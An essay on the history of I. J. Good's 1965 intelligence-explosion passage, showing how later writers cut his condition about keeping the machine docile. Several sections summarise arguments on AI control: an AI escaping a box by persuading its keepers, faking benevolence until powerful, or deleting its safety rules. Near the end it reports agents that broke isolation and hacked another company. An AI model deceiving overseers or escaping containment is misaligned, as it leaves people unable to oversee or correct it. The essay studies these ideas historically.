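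Yudkowsky acknowledged that his cases oversimplified by compressing several independent questions into one scale. He proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns it expected and say which possible curves it thought history ruled out. Someone who expected a fizzle would have to explain how evolution produced human brains without exponentially more effort, and someone who expected an explosion would have to account for the steady progress of chess programs and computer chips. He doubted that this would reveal when an explosion might occur, but he hoped it might show whether to expect one at all.

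## The condition about control that the quotations left out

In 1965, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but he attached a condition in the same sentence. Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky all quoted the claim without the condition, which is the only part of the passage where Good admits that something could go wrong.

### Where each quotation stops

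| Text | Punctuation of the key phrase | Good's references to his earlier texts | How the last sentence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | “intelligence explosion,” | Present | "need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough…" |
| Chalmers, 2010 | “intelligence explosion”, | Absent | "need ever make." |
| MIRI, FAQ | ‘intelligence explosion’, | Absent | "need ever make." |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | “intelligence explosion,” | Absent | "need ever make." |

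None of the three later writers marks either gap with an ellipsis. A full stop after "make" looks like Good's own, so a reader has no reason to suspect the sentence went on.

Leaving out the condition does not weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion. The condition applies only to Good's claim about the last invention, and people would be "left far behind" whether or not the first machine was docile. But without it, that claim is stronger than the one Good made, which was that people could stop inventing provided the machine helped them control it.

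Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky could have avoided cutting off Good's condition by ending their quotations one sentence earlier, because none of them needed the claim about the last invention. Neither Chalmers's premises nor Muehlhauser's explanation in the FAQ depends on it, and Yudkowsky was asking how much an AI gains by using its own work to improve itself. They probably kept the line because it makes a good ending.

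### Who cut it first

Good himself was the first to make the claim without the condition, in the conclusions of the same article, where he adds only that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way".

The shortened quotation dates back to at least September 2007, when a Slashdot reader announcing the Singularity Summit ended it at the same word. That was two years before Chalmers's talk in New York, so Chalmers did not start the practice. He may have copied a shortened version, or he may have chosen to stop there himself.

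Ending the quotation at "need ever make" seems to come naturally. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends it there too, although its compiler had probably read the whole article, since several of the other quotations come from technical parts that few people cite.

The FAQ's punctuation is weak evidence that Muehlhauser copied the quotation from Chalmers. Good put the comma inside the quotation marks, while Chalmers and Muehlhauser put it outside. The FAQ also uses single quotation marks, as did the journal that published Chalmers's paper. But Muehlhauser punctuates his own sentences the same way. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he puts the word "mind" in single marks with the comma outside. He could have typed out Good's original and produced the same result.

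Muehlhauser probably knew about the condition, since he seems to have had a copy of the whole article by early 2011. In the preface to his online book, he put an ellipsis where Good's bracketed references had been, so he, or whoever he copied, had seen the full paragraph. Yudkowsky's punctuation matches Good's, but it is also the normal American style. His citation links to a copy of Good's article on the website Accelerating Future, though that doesn't prove he took the quotation from there.

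Wikipedia could have been another source for a shortened version. Knowledge (XXG)'s *I. J. Good*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on him, includes the condition and the two sentences after it. But the copy also covers AI developments from the 2020s, so it doesn't show what Wikipedia's readers saw in 2009 or 2010.

### Chalmers on constraining AI

Chalmers devotes two sections of his 2010 paper to the problem of control, which the omitted words raise. He asks how people could make a good outcome more likely and divides the possible measures into internal constraints, on how an AI is made, and external constraints, on its relations with us. He warns that competition for money, military advantage or intellectual success may lead builders to ignore both.

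One internal constraint is to build an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. This is probably the nearest thing in the paper to Good's docile machine. Chalmers thinks it could be a useful first step but not a lasting solution, because somebody will eventually create AIs with capacities like ours, if only by emulating brains, and people will then have to deal with machines that have goals.

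He therefore concentrates on what the machines value. He expects each generation's values to influence the next, so the values of the early machines may largely decide what happens once there is AI++. Emulated or enhanced people would start with human values, whose faults we at least understand. Machines of other kinds are harder to get right, and he sees a trap in each of two approaches:

- An AI that wants human values to be fulfilled might achieve this by changing what we value.
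- An AI that values the same things we do might compete with us for them.

An AI can be dangerous without being hostile. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, Chalmers writes, "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run". He rejects Hanson's suggestion that it matters more for an AI to obey the law than to share our values. He argues that a much more powerful system would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

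Designers' control over an AI's values also depends on how they make it. If they program it directly, they may be able to write its goals in. If it learns or evolves, they can only reward or select certain behaviour. Chalmers finds evolution "particularly worrying", because systems that evolved by reproducing successfully are not especially likely to defer to another species. Yet in New York he had said he thought simulated evolution, one of the hardest methods to control, was the most likely to produce superior machines.

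Chalmers cites Yudkowsky for the Institute's own approach. Yudkowsky wanted designers to prove that an AI would always have benign values and would create only successors that had them too. Chalmers calls this "a sort of ideal", but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI+ or AI++ to come about that way. Even if designers get an AI's values right, those values could be lost later. In a crisis, for example, the AI might have to create a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right.

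Chalmers also suggests giving the first AIs a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before they allow the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion". Good, by contrast, saw a machine's refusal to design its replacement as an obstacle and looked for a way around it.

All this assumes that a machine could be extremely intelligent whatever its values. Chalmers associates this view with David Hume and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being is also fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion." Chalmers leans toward Hume but is not certain. Good's condition makes more sense on Hume's view, because on Kant's view a sufficiently intelligent machine might treat us well without being docile.

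### Locking the machine in

The main external constraint is the "leakproof singularity" that Chalmers had proposed in New York, which would confine the machines to a simulated world. In the paper he argues that a perfect version is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the simulated world to get anything from it, and once they do, information leaks out and affects them.

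A machine that can talk to its keepers is harder to contain. It could tell them how many lives it would save if they let it out. An AI++ could work out from human psychology what to say, and might manage this without any conversation if it had read human texts. Chalmers cites experiments from 2002 in which Yudkowsky had people play the AI and try to persuade others to release them. He therefore wants to keep information about us out of the simulated world, and even to remove hints that anyone designed it.

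Good expected to learn how to control the machine by asking it, while Chalmers thinks that talking to it is one of the most likely ways to lose control. They are partly thinking of different machines, though. Good's is already ultraintelligent, and Chalmers thinks an AI++ that wants to escape almost certainly cannot be confined. He recommends simulated worlds for AI and the early stages of AI+, when he thinks people could at least observe the systems for a time without handing them control.

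Chalmers also seems to have become more reluctant to shut down machines after speaking in New York. According to *The New Atlantis*, he talked there about terminating undesirable ones. In the paper, he writes that switching off a simulation might be "a form of genocide" if the systems in it are conscious. He suggests slowing it down instead, while people work on other systems in other simulated worlds.

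*Good 1964*, a flyingpenguin blog post that reproduces the whole passage, makes a related complaint about Good's condition. It compares the wish for a docile intelligence with men's fear of educated women and with America's denial of education to Black people. The comparison is fair only if the machine has interests that people would be suppressing, a question Good doesn't discuss in the passage.

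Chalmers does not present any of this as an answer to Good. He refers readers to the Institute's book-length web document "Creating Friendly AI", which he says covers most of the questions about values in much more depth. Good had raised both the explosion and the problem of control in a single paragraph, but a reader of Chalmers could easily credit him with only the first and the Institute with the second.

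### The Institute on docile machines

The Institute's writers had reason to discuss Good's condition and to disagree with it. In the FAQ, Muehlhauser writes that AIs with many different goals could benefit from "faking benevolence until they are powerful", which would make safety tests very difficult. If so, a machine could seem docile and give people instructions for controlling it that would not work.

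He also argues against the usual alternatives, such as keeping the machine in a box as an oracle that answers questions but has no internet access. He expects the builders to be tempted to let it out, because with more resources it could more easily achieve the goals they gave it. It would also be better at persuading people than we can imagine. Even if one team kept its machine locked up, other teams would build more, perhaps within weeks and perhaps within decades.

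Good (1962) had a similar worry. He wanted a single machine under the United Nations because otherwise "there would be a danger that the machines would come into conflict". He was thinking of machines that fight one another, and Muehlhauser of machines that nobody can contain, but both problems get worse as more teams build such machines.

Muehlhauser rejects rules and filters that block harmful actions, because they "pit human design skills against superintelligence". The machine could delete the rule, build another machine without it, or trick people into removing it. Making the rule one of the machine's goals would avoid this, since the machine would not try to remove its own goals. But nobody knows how to define "harm" safely. If it means pain, the machine might rewire people so they could not feel it.

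In a footnote to his 2013 report, Yudkowsky writes that whether a powerful AI is good or bad would "depend strictly on the AI's goal system". He calls this a large discussion far beyond the scope of the paper and summarizes it only briefly.

It is therefore unlikely that anyone dropped the condition to hide the danger. The Institute existed largely to warn people about it, and a 1965 warning from a famous statistician would have helped. Its writers also knew that Good took the danger seriously. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite the 1959 lecture in which he mentions the extermination of the human race, and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970), in which he emphasizes the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine and suggests starting an association to deal with them.

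The simpler explanation is that all three writers were quoting Good on the explosion and meant to discuss control in their own way, or elsewhere. They may also have been glad to avoid his remedy, since anyone who quotes the condition on the first page has to explain why asking the machine for instructions is not enough. This second explanation is only a guess, and it fits the Institute's writers better than Chalmers, who had less at stake.

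The cut could still mislead people who read the paragraph on its own, on a slide or at the top of an article. They would have seen Good claim that the machine would end the need for human invention, with no sign that he had considered what the machine might do.

### Barrat puts the words back

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat drew attention to the omission in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. He took his title from Good's much-quoted line, though he uses "final" in a darker sense than Good's "last". In the Gizmodo extract, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat writes that people who quote Good "almost always" leave out two important ideas. One is the condition about control, and the other is the opening sentence of the article, where Good says that people need the machine to survive.

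Barrat first quotes the shortened passage, though he ends it with an ellipsis, and then gives the last sentence in full with the condition in italics. He concludes that Good knew such machines "could blow up in our faces" and did not think people would know how to control them, since the machine would have to tell them how.

He gives no count to support "almost always". The phrase fairly describes Chalmers, the FAQ, Yudkowsky and Awret's introduction to the journal symposium, but these writers were reading one another. Later quotations do include the condition. One is in an excerpt on the e-book service Bookmate, apparently from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls the passage "oft-quoted".

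Leaving out the condition makes Good look less cautious, while leaving out the opening sentence makes him look less hopeful. Barrat knew the condition, yet he says he had "always grouped" Good with optimists like Kurzweil, partly because of the opening sentence. So the shortened quotation does not fully explain Good's reputation as an optimist.

Barrat explains that sentence by Good's wartime experience. Machines had helped to save Britain from Germany, so Good might well have expected a better machine to save the world from its new problems. This is plausible, but Barrat has no statement from Good to support it. Barrat also suggests that Kennedy's assassination was among the events on Good's mind as he developed the idea, but Good finished his first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died, and had already described an explosion in the lecture that IBM printed in 1959.

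### Good's change of mind

Barrat's most interesting evidence comes from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. When Barrat visited her in Virginia after Good's death, she recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. A few days later she gave him some papers, including a short autobiography Good had written in 1998 on receiving the Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

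Writing about himself in the third person, Good quoted the opening sentence of his article, said he had written it "during the Cold War", and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

Everything known about this document seems to come from Barrat. The Wikipedia article calls it unpublished and relies on his account. The IEEE Computer Society's long biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not mention a change of mind, but its text dates from 1995 and later editors added little beyond his death. A shorter IEEE Computer Society page confirms that Good won the award in 1998 and does not mention extinction either.

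The 1998 text looks genuine, although Barrat is careless with some details in his own narrative. He says that Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, while the IEEE biography gives December 1916 and Hut 8. Barrat quotes the 1998 text directly, and it ends with a remark that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", which Good had made in the opening of his 1965 article. The playful third person is also like Good, who once announced in a paper that he would mainly review the writings of I. J. Good "because I have read them all carefully".

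Good's article still began with "survival" when Virginia Tech reissued its opening pages in 2005. This is little evidence against the story, because a reprint normally keeps the original wording.

The change was probably smaller than Barrat makes it sound. In 1959 Good had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes, and in 1965 he admitted that the machine's value might be negative. By 1998 he seems to have lost confidence that people would cooperate to control it. In 1962 he wanted the United Nations to be in charge, and in 1970 he was still discussing a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerized international cooperation. In the autobiography, he says people will fail because of competition between countries, and he no longer mentions a machine docile enough to help them.

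## How much of the passage's fame is due to Chalmers and the Institute

Chalmers and the Singularity Institute could have made Good's passage a standard text by showing it to people who would not otherwise have come across it, or by settling which parts people quote and how they interpret them. It is harder to argue that they did the first, because Vernor Vinge had already quoted the whole passage in 1993, in an essay that was easy to find.

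### Vinge's essay and its copies

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. NASA kept a copy on its technical reports server, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version that winter. Vinge let anyone copy and distribute the essay if they kept it whole and included the permission notice. One copy, titled *Technological Singularity*, is on a Carnegie Mellon University website. Another is on Ray Kurzweil's website as *What is the Singularity?*, which was also the title of the Institute's old explainer. It is not clear when either copy went online.

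All these versions include the control condition, so people who read Good's passage in Vinge saw the part that Chalmers later left out. Vinge typed "any any man" by mistake, and the copy on Kurzweil's site repeats the error. The Carnegie Mellon copy doesn't, and it introduces Good in slightly different words, so it probably comes from the magazine version. Differences like these can sometimes show where a writer found a quotation.

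Vinge also added to the quotation, after an ellipsis, Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which in 1993 could still have come true. By the time Chalmers and the Institute's writers quoted the passage, the forecast had failed, and they left it out. The omission made the passage easier to use, because it no longer contained a date that skeptics could point to.

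Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine such a machine and use its results safely, which he described as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and sooner or later the prisoner would give them "helpful advice" that led to escape. The same argument counts against Good's control condition.

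Vinge quoted more of the passage than Chalmers did, 17 years earlier, but he used it differently. Before mentioning Good, he argues in his own words that minds greater than ours would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds. Good then appears after von Neumann in a short history of the idea, as someone who saw it early. Vinge does not examine Good's argument step by step.

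Vinge was still recommending Good twelve years later. His notes for a September 2005 conference, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), list several possible paths to the singularity, with something to read for each. Good's article comes first under the path where AI research succeeds. Most of the other entries are science fiction, including one of Vinge's own stories.

Other writers at that time often associated the idea with Vinge. Moravec published equations for it in 1999 as "Simple equations for Vinge's technological singularity", and a later version in 2003 as "Simpler equations for Vinge's technological singularity". Yudkowsky did credit Good with the intelligence explosion in his 2006 draft, but he was already working for the Institute. Anyone who followed the subject before 2007 could have known Good's passage, but they would probably have thought of the idea as Vinge's.

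Vinge may also deserve some of the credit for Chalmers's quotation, since Chalmers cites Vinge's 1993 essay. If Chalmers first saw the passage there, then Vinge had kept it available and Chalmers made it known to a new audience.

### What the citation counts leave open

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 312 citations of Good's article in April 2026. In August 2026 the Australian National University's page for Chalmers's paper listed 427 citations, a count from the citation service SciVal. Chalmers's paper had therefore collected more citations in 16 years than Good's article had in about 60, although the two services don't count exactly the same publications. If they did, at least 115 works would cite Chalmers but not Good, so reading about the passage in Chalmers did not always lead people to cite it.

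These totals cannot show whether Chalmers made Good famous. Yearly figures would be more useful. A sharp rise in citations of Good between 2010 and 2013 would suggest that Chalmers and the Institute were responsible. If the rise began in 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would be an equally good explanation. If it began in the 2020s, the most likely cause would be the success of AI.

Even yearly figures would miss some of Chalmers's influence, because scholars generally prefer to cite the original source of an idea. An author who learned of Good from Chalmers might look up the article and cite only Good.

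The citation count for Good's article is also an uncertain measure of the passage's fame. Most of the article is about memory, meaning and neural networks, and some of the 312 works may cite it for those subjects. The count also leaves out blogs and lectures that quote the passage, and much of its early circulation was informal, including the Slashdot announcement of 2007.

### Five later uses of Good

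The wording of later quotations is more informative. Nick Bostrom quotes the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), as excerpted on Bookmate. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, also quotes it, as does Ord's 2026 paper on the dynamics of such explosions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Good without quoting him. The reference site History of Information has an entry on him, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

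| Text | Where Good appears | Where the quotation stops | Is Chalmers cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 (on Bookmate) | After Bostrom has described the scenario | At the end of Good's sentence, with the control condition | Not where he quotes Good |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | At the start of the first section after the summary | At "need ever make", with a full stop | Not where they introduce the idea |
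| Ord, 2026 | In the second paragraph | At "left far behind", with an ellipsis | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | In the first sentence, as the first reference | They don't quote him | No |
| History of Information, undated | He is the subject of the entry | At "need ever make", with a full stop | No |

Bostrom calls the passage "oft-quoted", but four years earlier Chalmers wrote that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time. In between, Chalmers, Awret, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Barrat all quoted the passage, which is probably the best evidence that the years around 2010 made a difference to its fame. However, Chalmers meant the article's reception among academics, while Bostrom may have been thinking partly of people who had been reading Vinge for twenty years.

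Bostrom didn't need Chalmers or the Institute to find Good. He had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and he quotes Good's condition about keeping the machine under control, which Chalmers's shortened version omits, so he did not copy the passage from Chalmers. He says only that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials.

Two of the texts end the quotation where Chalmers did, without marking the cut. But both put the comma inside the quotation marks after "intelligence explosion", as Good did and Chalmers did not. Yudkowsky's 2013 report matches them more closely, with both the comma and the full stop. Davidson and colleagues may have made the cut themselves, since they give the publication details of Good's article in a footnote. They date it 1965 in the text and 1966 in the footnote, so the old uncertainty about the year remains.

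Ord avoids the problem by ending his quotation one clause before the claim about the last invention, which he doesn't need, and marking the omission with an ellipsis.

These texts are also connected to one another. Tom Davidson co-wrote both the Forethought paper and the paper by Chan and colleagues. Ord thanks Davidson and William MacAskill for discussions, and Chan and colleagues cite Ord. If one of these people usually started with Good, the others could easily have picked up the habit. The similar openings are therefore weaker evidence that everyone in the field starts with Good than they would be if the writers had no connection.

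### Good's name on newer arguments

Later writers have stayed closer to Good's passage than to Chalmers's premises. Davidson and colleagues quote Good and then ask what "better machines" would consist of. They distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. The first loop is delayed by about three months to train a new model, the second by many months to bring new chip designs into production, and the third by years to build new factories.

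They then estimate whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the work. If doubling research input more than doubles output, each doubling takes less time than the last. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. This question is close to the one behind Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but they don't mention him when they raise it, and their evidence comes from measurements of software and hardware research.

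Chan and colleagues use the same approach and call the key number *r*. If AI does all the research and there is no other bottleneck, progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate when *r* is 1, and accelerates when *r* is above 1. Chalmers's example, in which each machine is 10% better than the last, would have an *r* of about 1 if each machine took equally long to develop. Chan and colleagues' central estimates for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the range of uncertainty extends well below 1. Chalmers could only say that his argument depended on such a relationship, but researchers can now roughly estimate something like it.

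The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe also starts differently from Good's, with many systems about as good as expert researchers. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so this output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

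This is much closer to Salamon's point at the 2009 Summit about copying the first digital intelligence. But Chan and colleagues didn't necessarily get the idea from her, because Solomonoff had in 1985 discussed the rapid growth of artificial researchers.

The Institute's influence on the vocabulary is clearer. Ord calls the process "recursive self-improvement" and cites Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", which the Institute published in 2001. Two of the works that Chan and colleagues cite, one by Anthropic staff and one by a group that includes economists, have the same phrase in their titles. The texts from 2025 and 2026 all have "intelligence explosion" in their titles, the phrase that replaced "singularity" on the Institute's public pages. Good used that phrase first, so this shows only that the Institute's choice of words prevailed, and other people may have preferred them for their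 own reasons.

Chalmers had less success in reserving "singularity" for Good's kind of explosion. Ord cites Chalmers but uses the word only for a quantity that goes to infinity at a particular date, which is nearly what Chalmers called the very strict sense.

Only some later writers have adopted the Institute's reading of Good. Ord says that Good introduced the idea of AI systems "increasing their own intelligence", which is how Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had described it. But Davidson and colleagues write of AI that creates better AI, and Chan and colleagues of AI systems that design "ever-better successors". Both descriptions are closer to Good's passage than the Institute's was.

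### Why Good and not Solomonoff

Chalmers's attention does not seem to have been enough on its own to make an old article famous. In the opening pages of his 2010 paper, he credits Good and Solomonoff with an argument each and explains both arguments. Yet in 2026 Ord still describes the work of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil on this mathematics as a "little-known earlier literature".

Chalmers quoted a whole paragraph of Good's but only described Solomonoff's argument. That difference is partly due to Good, whose paragraph is short and needs no equations. Vinge, the Slashdot reader, Chalmers and Bostrom all quoted it, for different audiences and over more than twenty years. Good also had a more public career than most statisticians. According to History of Information, Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers and artificial intelligence for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

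The same entry credits Good with originating the concept of the technological singularity, a stronger claim than most of the writers who made him known had made. Vinge had quoted von Neumann's remark from the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though he thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary technical progress. Chalmers had pointed to a 1932 science-fiction story. The entry does not explain how Good came to be regarded as the founder, but it quotes his paragraph in the form Chalmers used and, like Vinge and Chalmers, applies the word "singularity" to it, though the paragraph doesn't contain the word.

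By September 2026 Good no longer needed an introduction. In 2010 Chalmers had used Good's standing to persuade academics that the subject was respectable. Chan and colleagues do not explain who Good was. They cite him and Alan Turing for the statement that computer scientists have "long theorized" about AI systems that design their successors. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

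None of the 92 works they cite is by Chalmers, Yudkowsky or the Institute's other writers from those years, although they cite Ord, who refers to both Chalmers and Yudkowsky. Recent events gave them a much stronger reason to write about an intelligence explosion than anything Chalmers had said. They report, for example, that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anybody who saw such figures might have looked for the first person to predict where the trend could lead. Chalmers and the Institute had by then helped to make Good the obvious answer, but Vinge's essay would also have led them to him.

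Chan and colleagues cite Good again in their conclusion, for the claim that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in human history. The closest line in his passage is the one about the last invention. They don't mention his control condition, but much of their paper is about the problem it raises. They warn that using AI systems to oversee other AI systems "remains an unsolved challenge", and they describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face.
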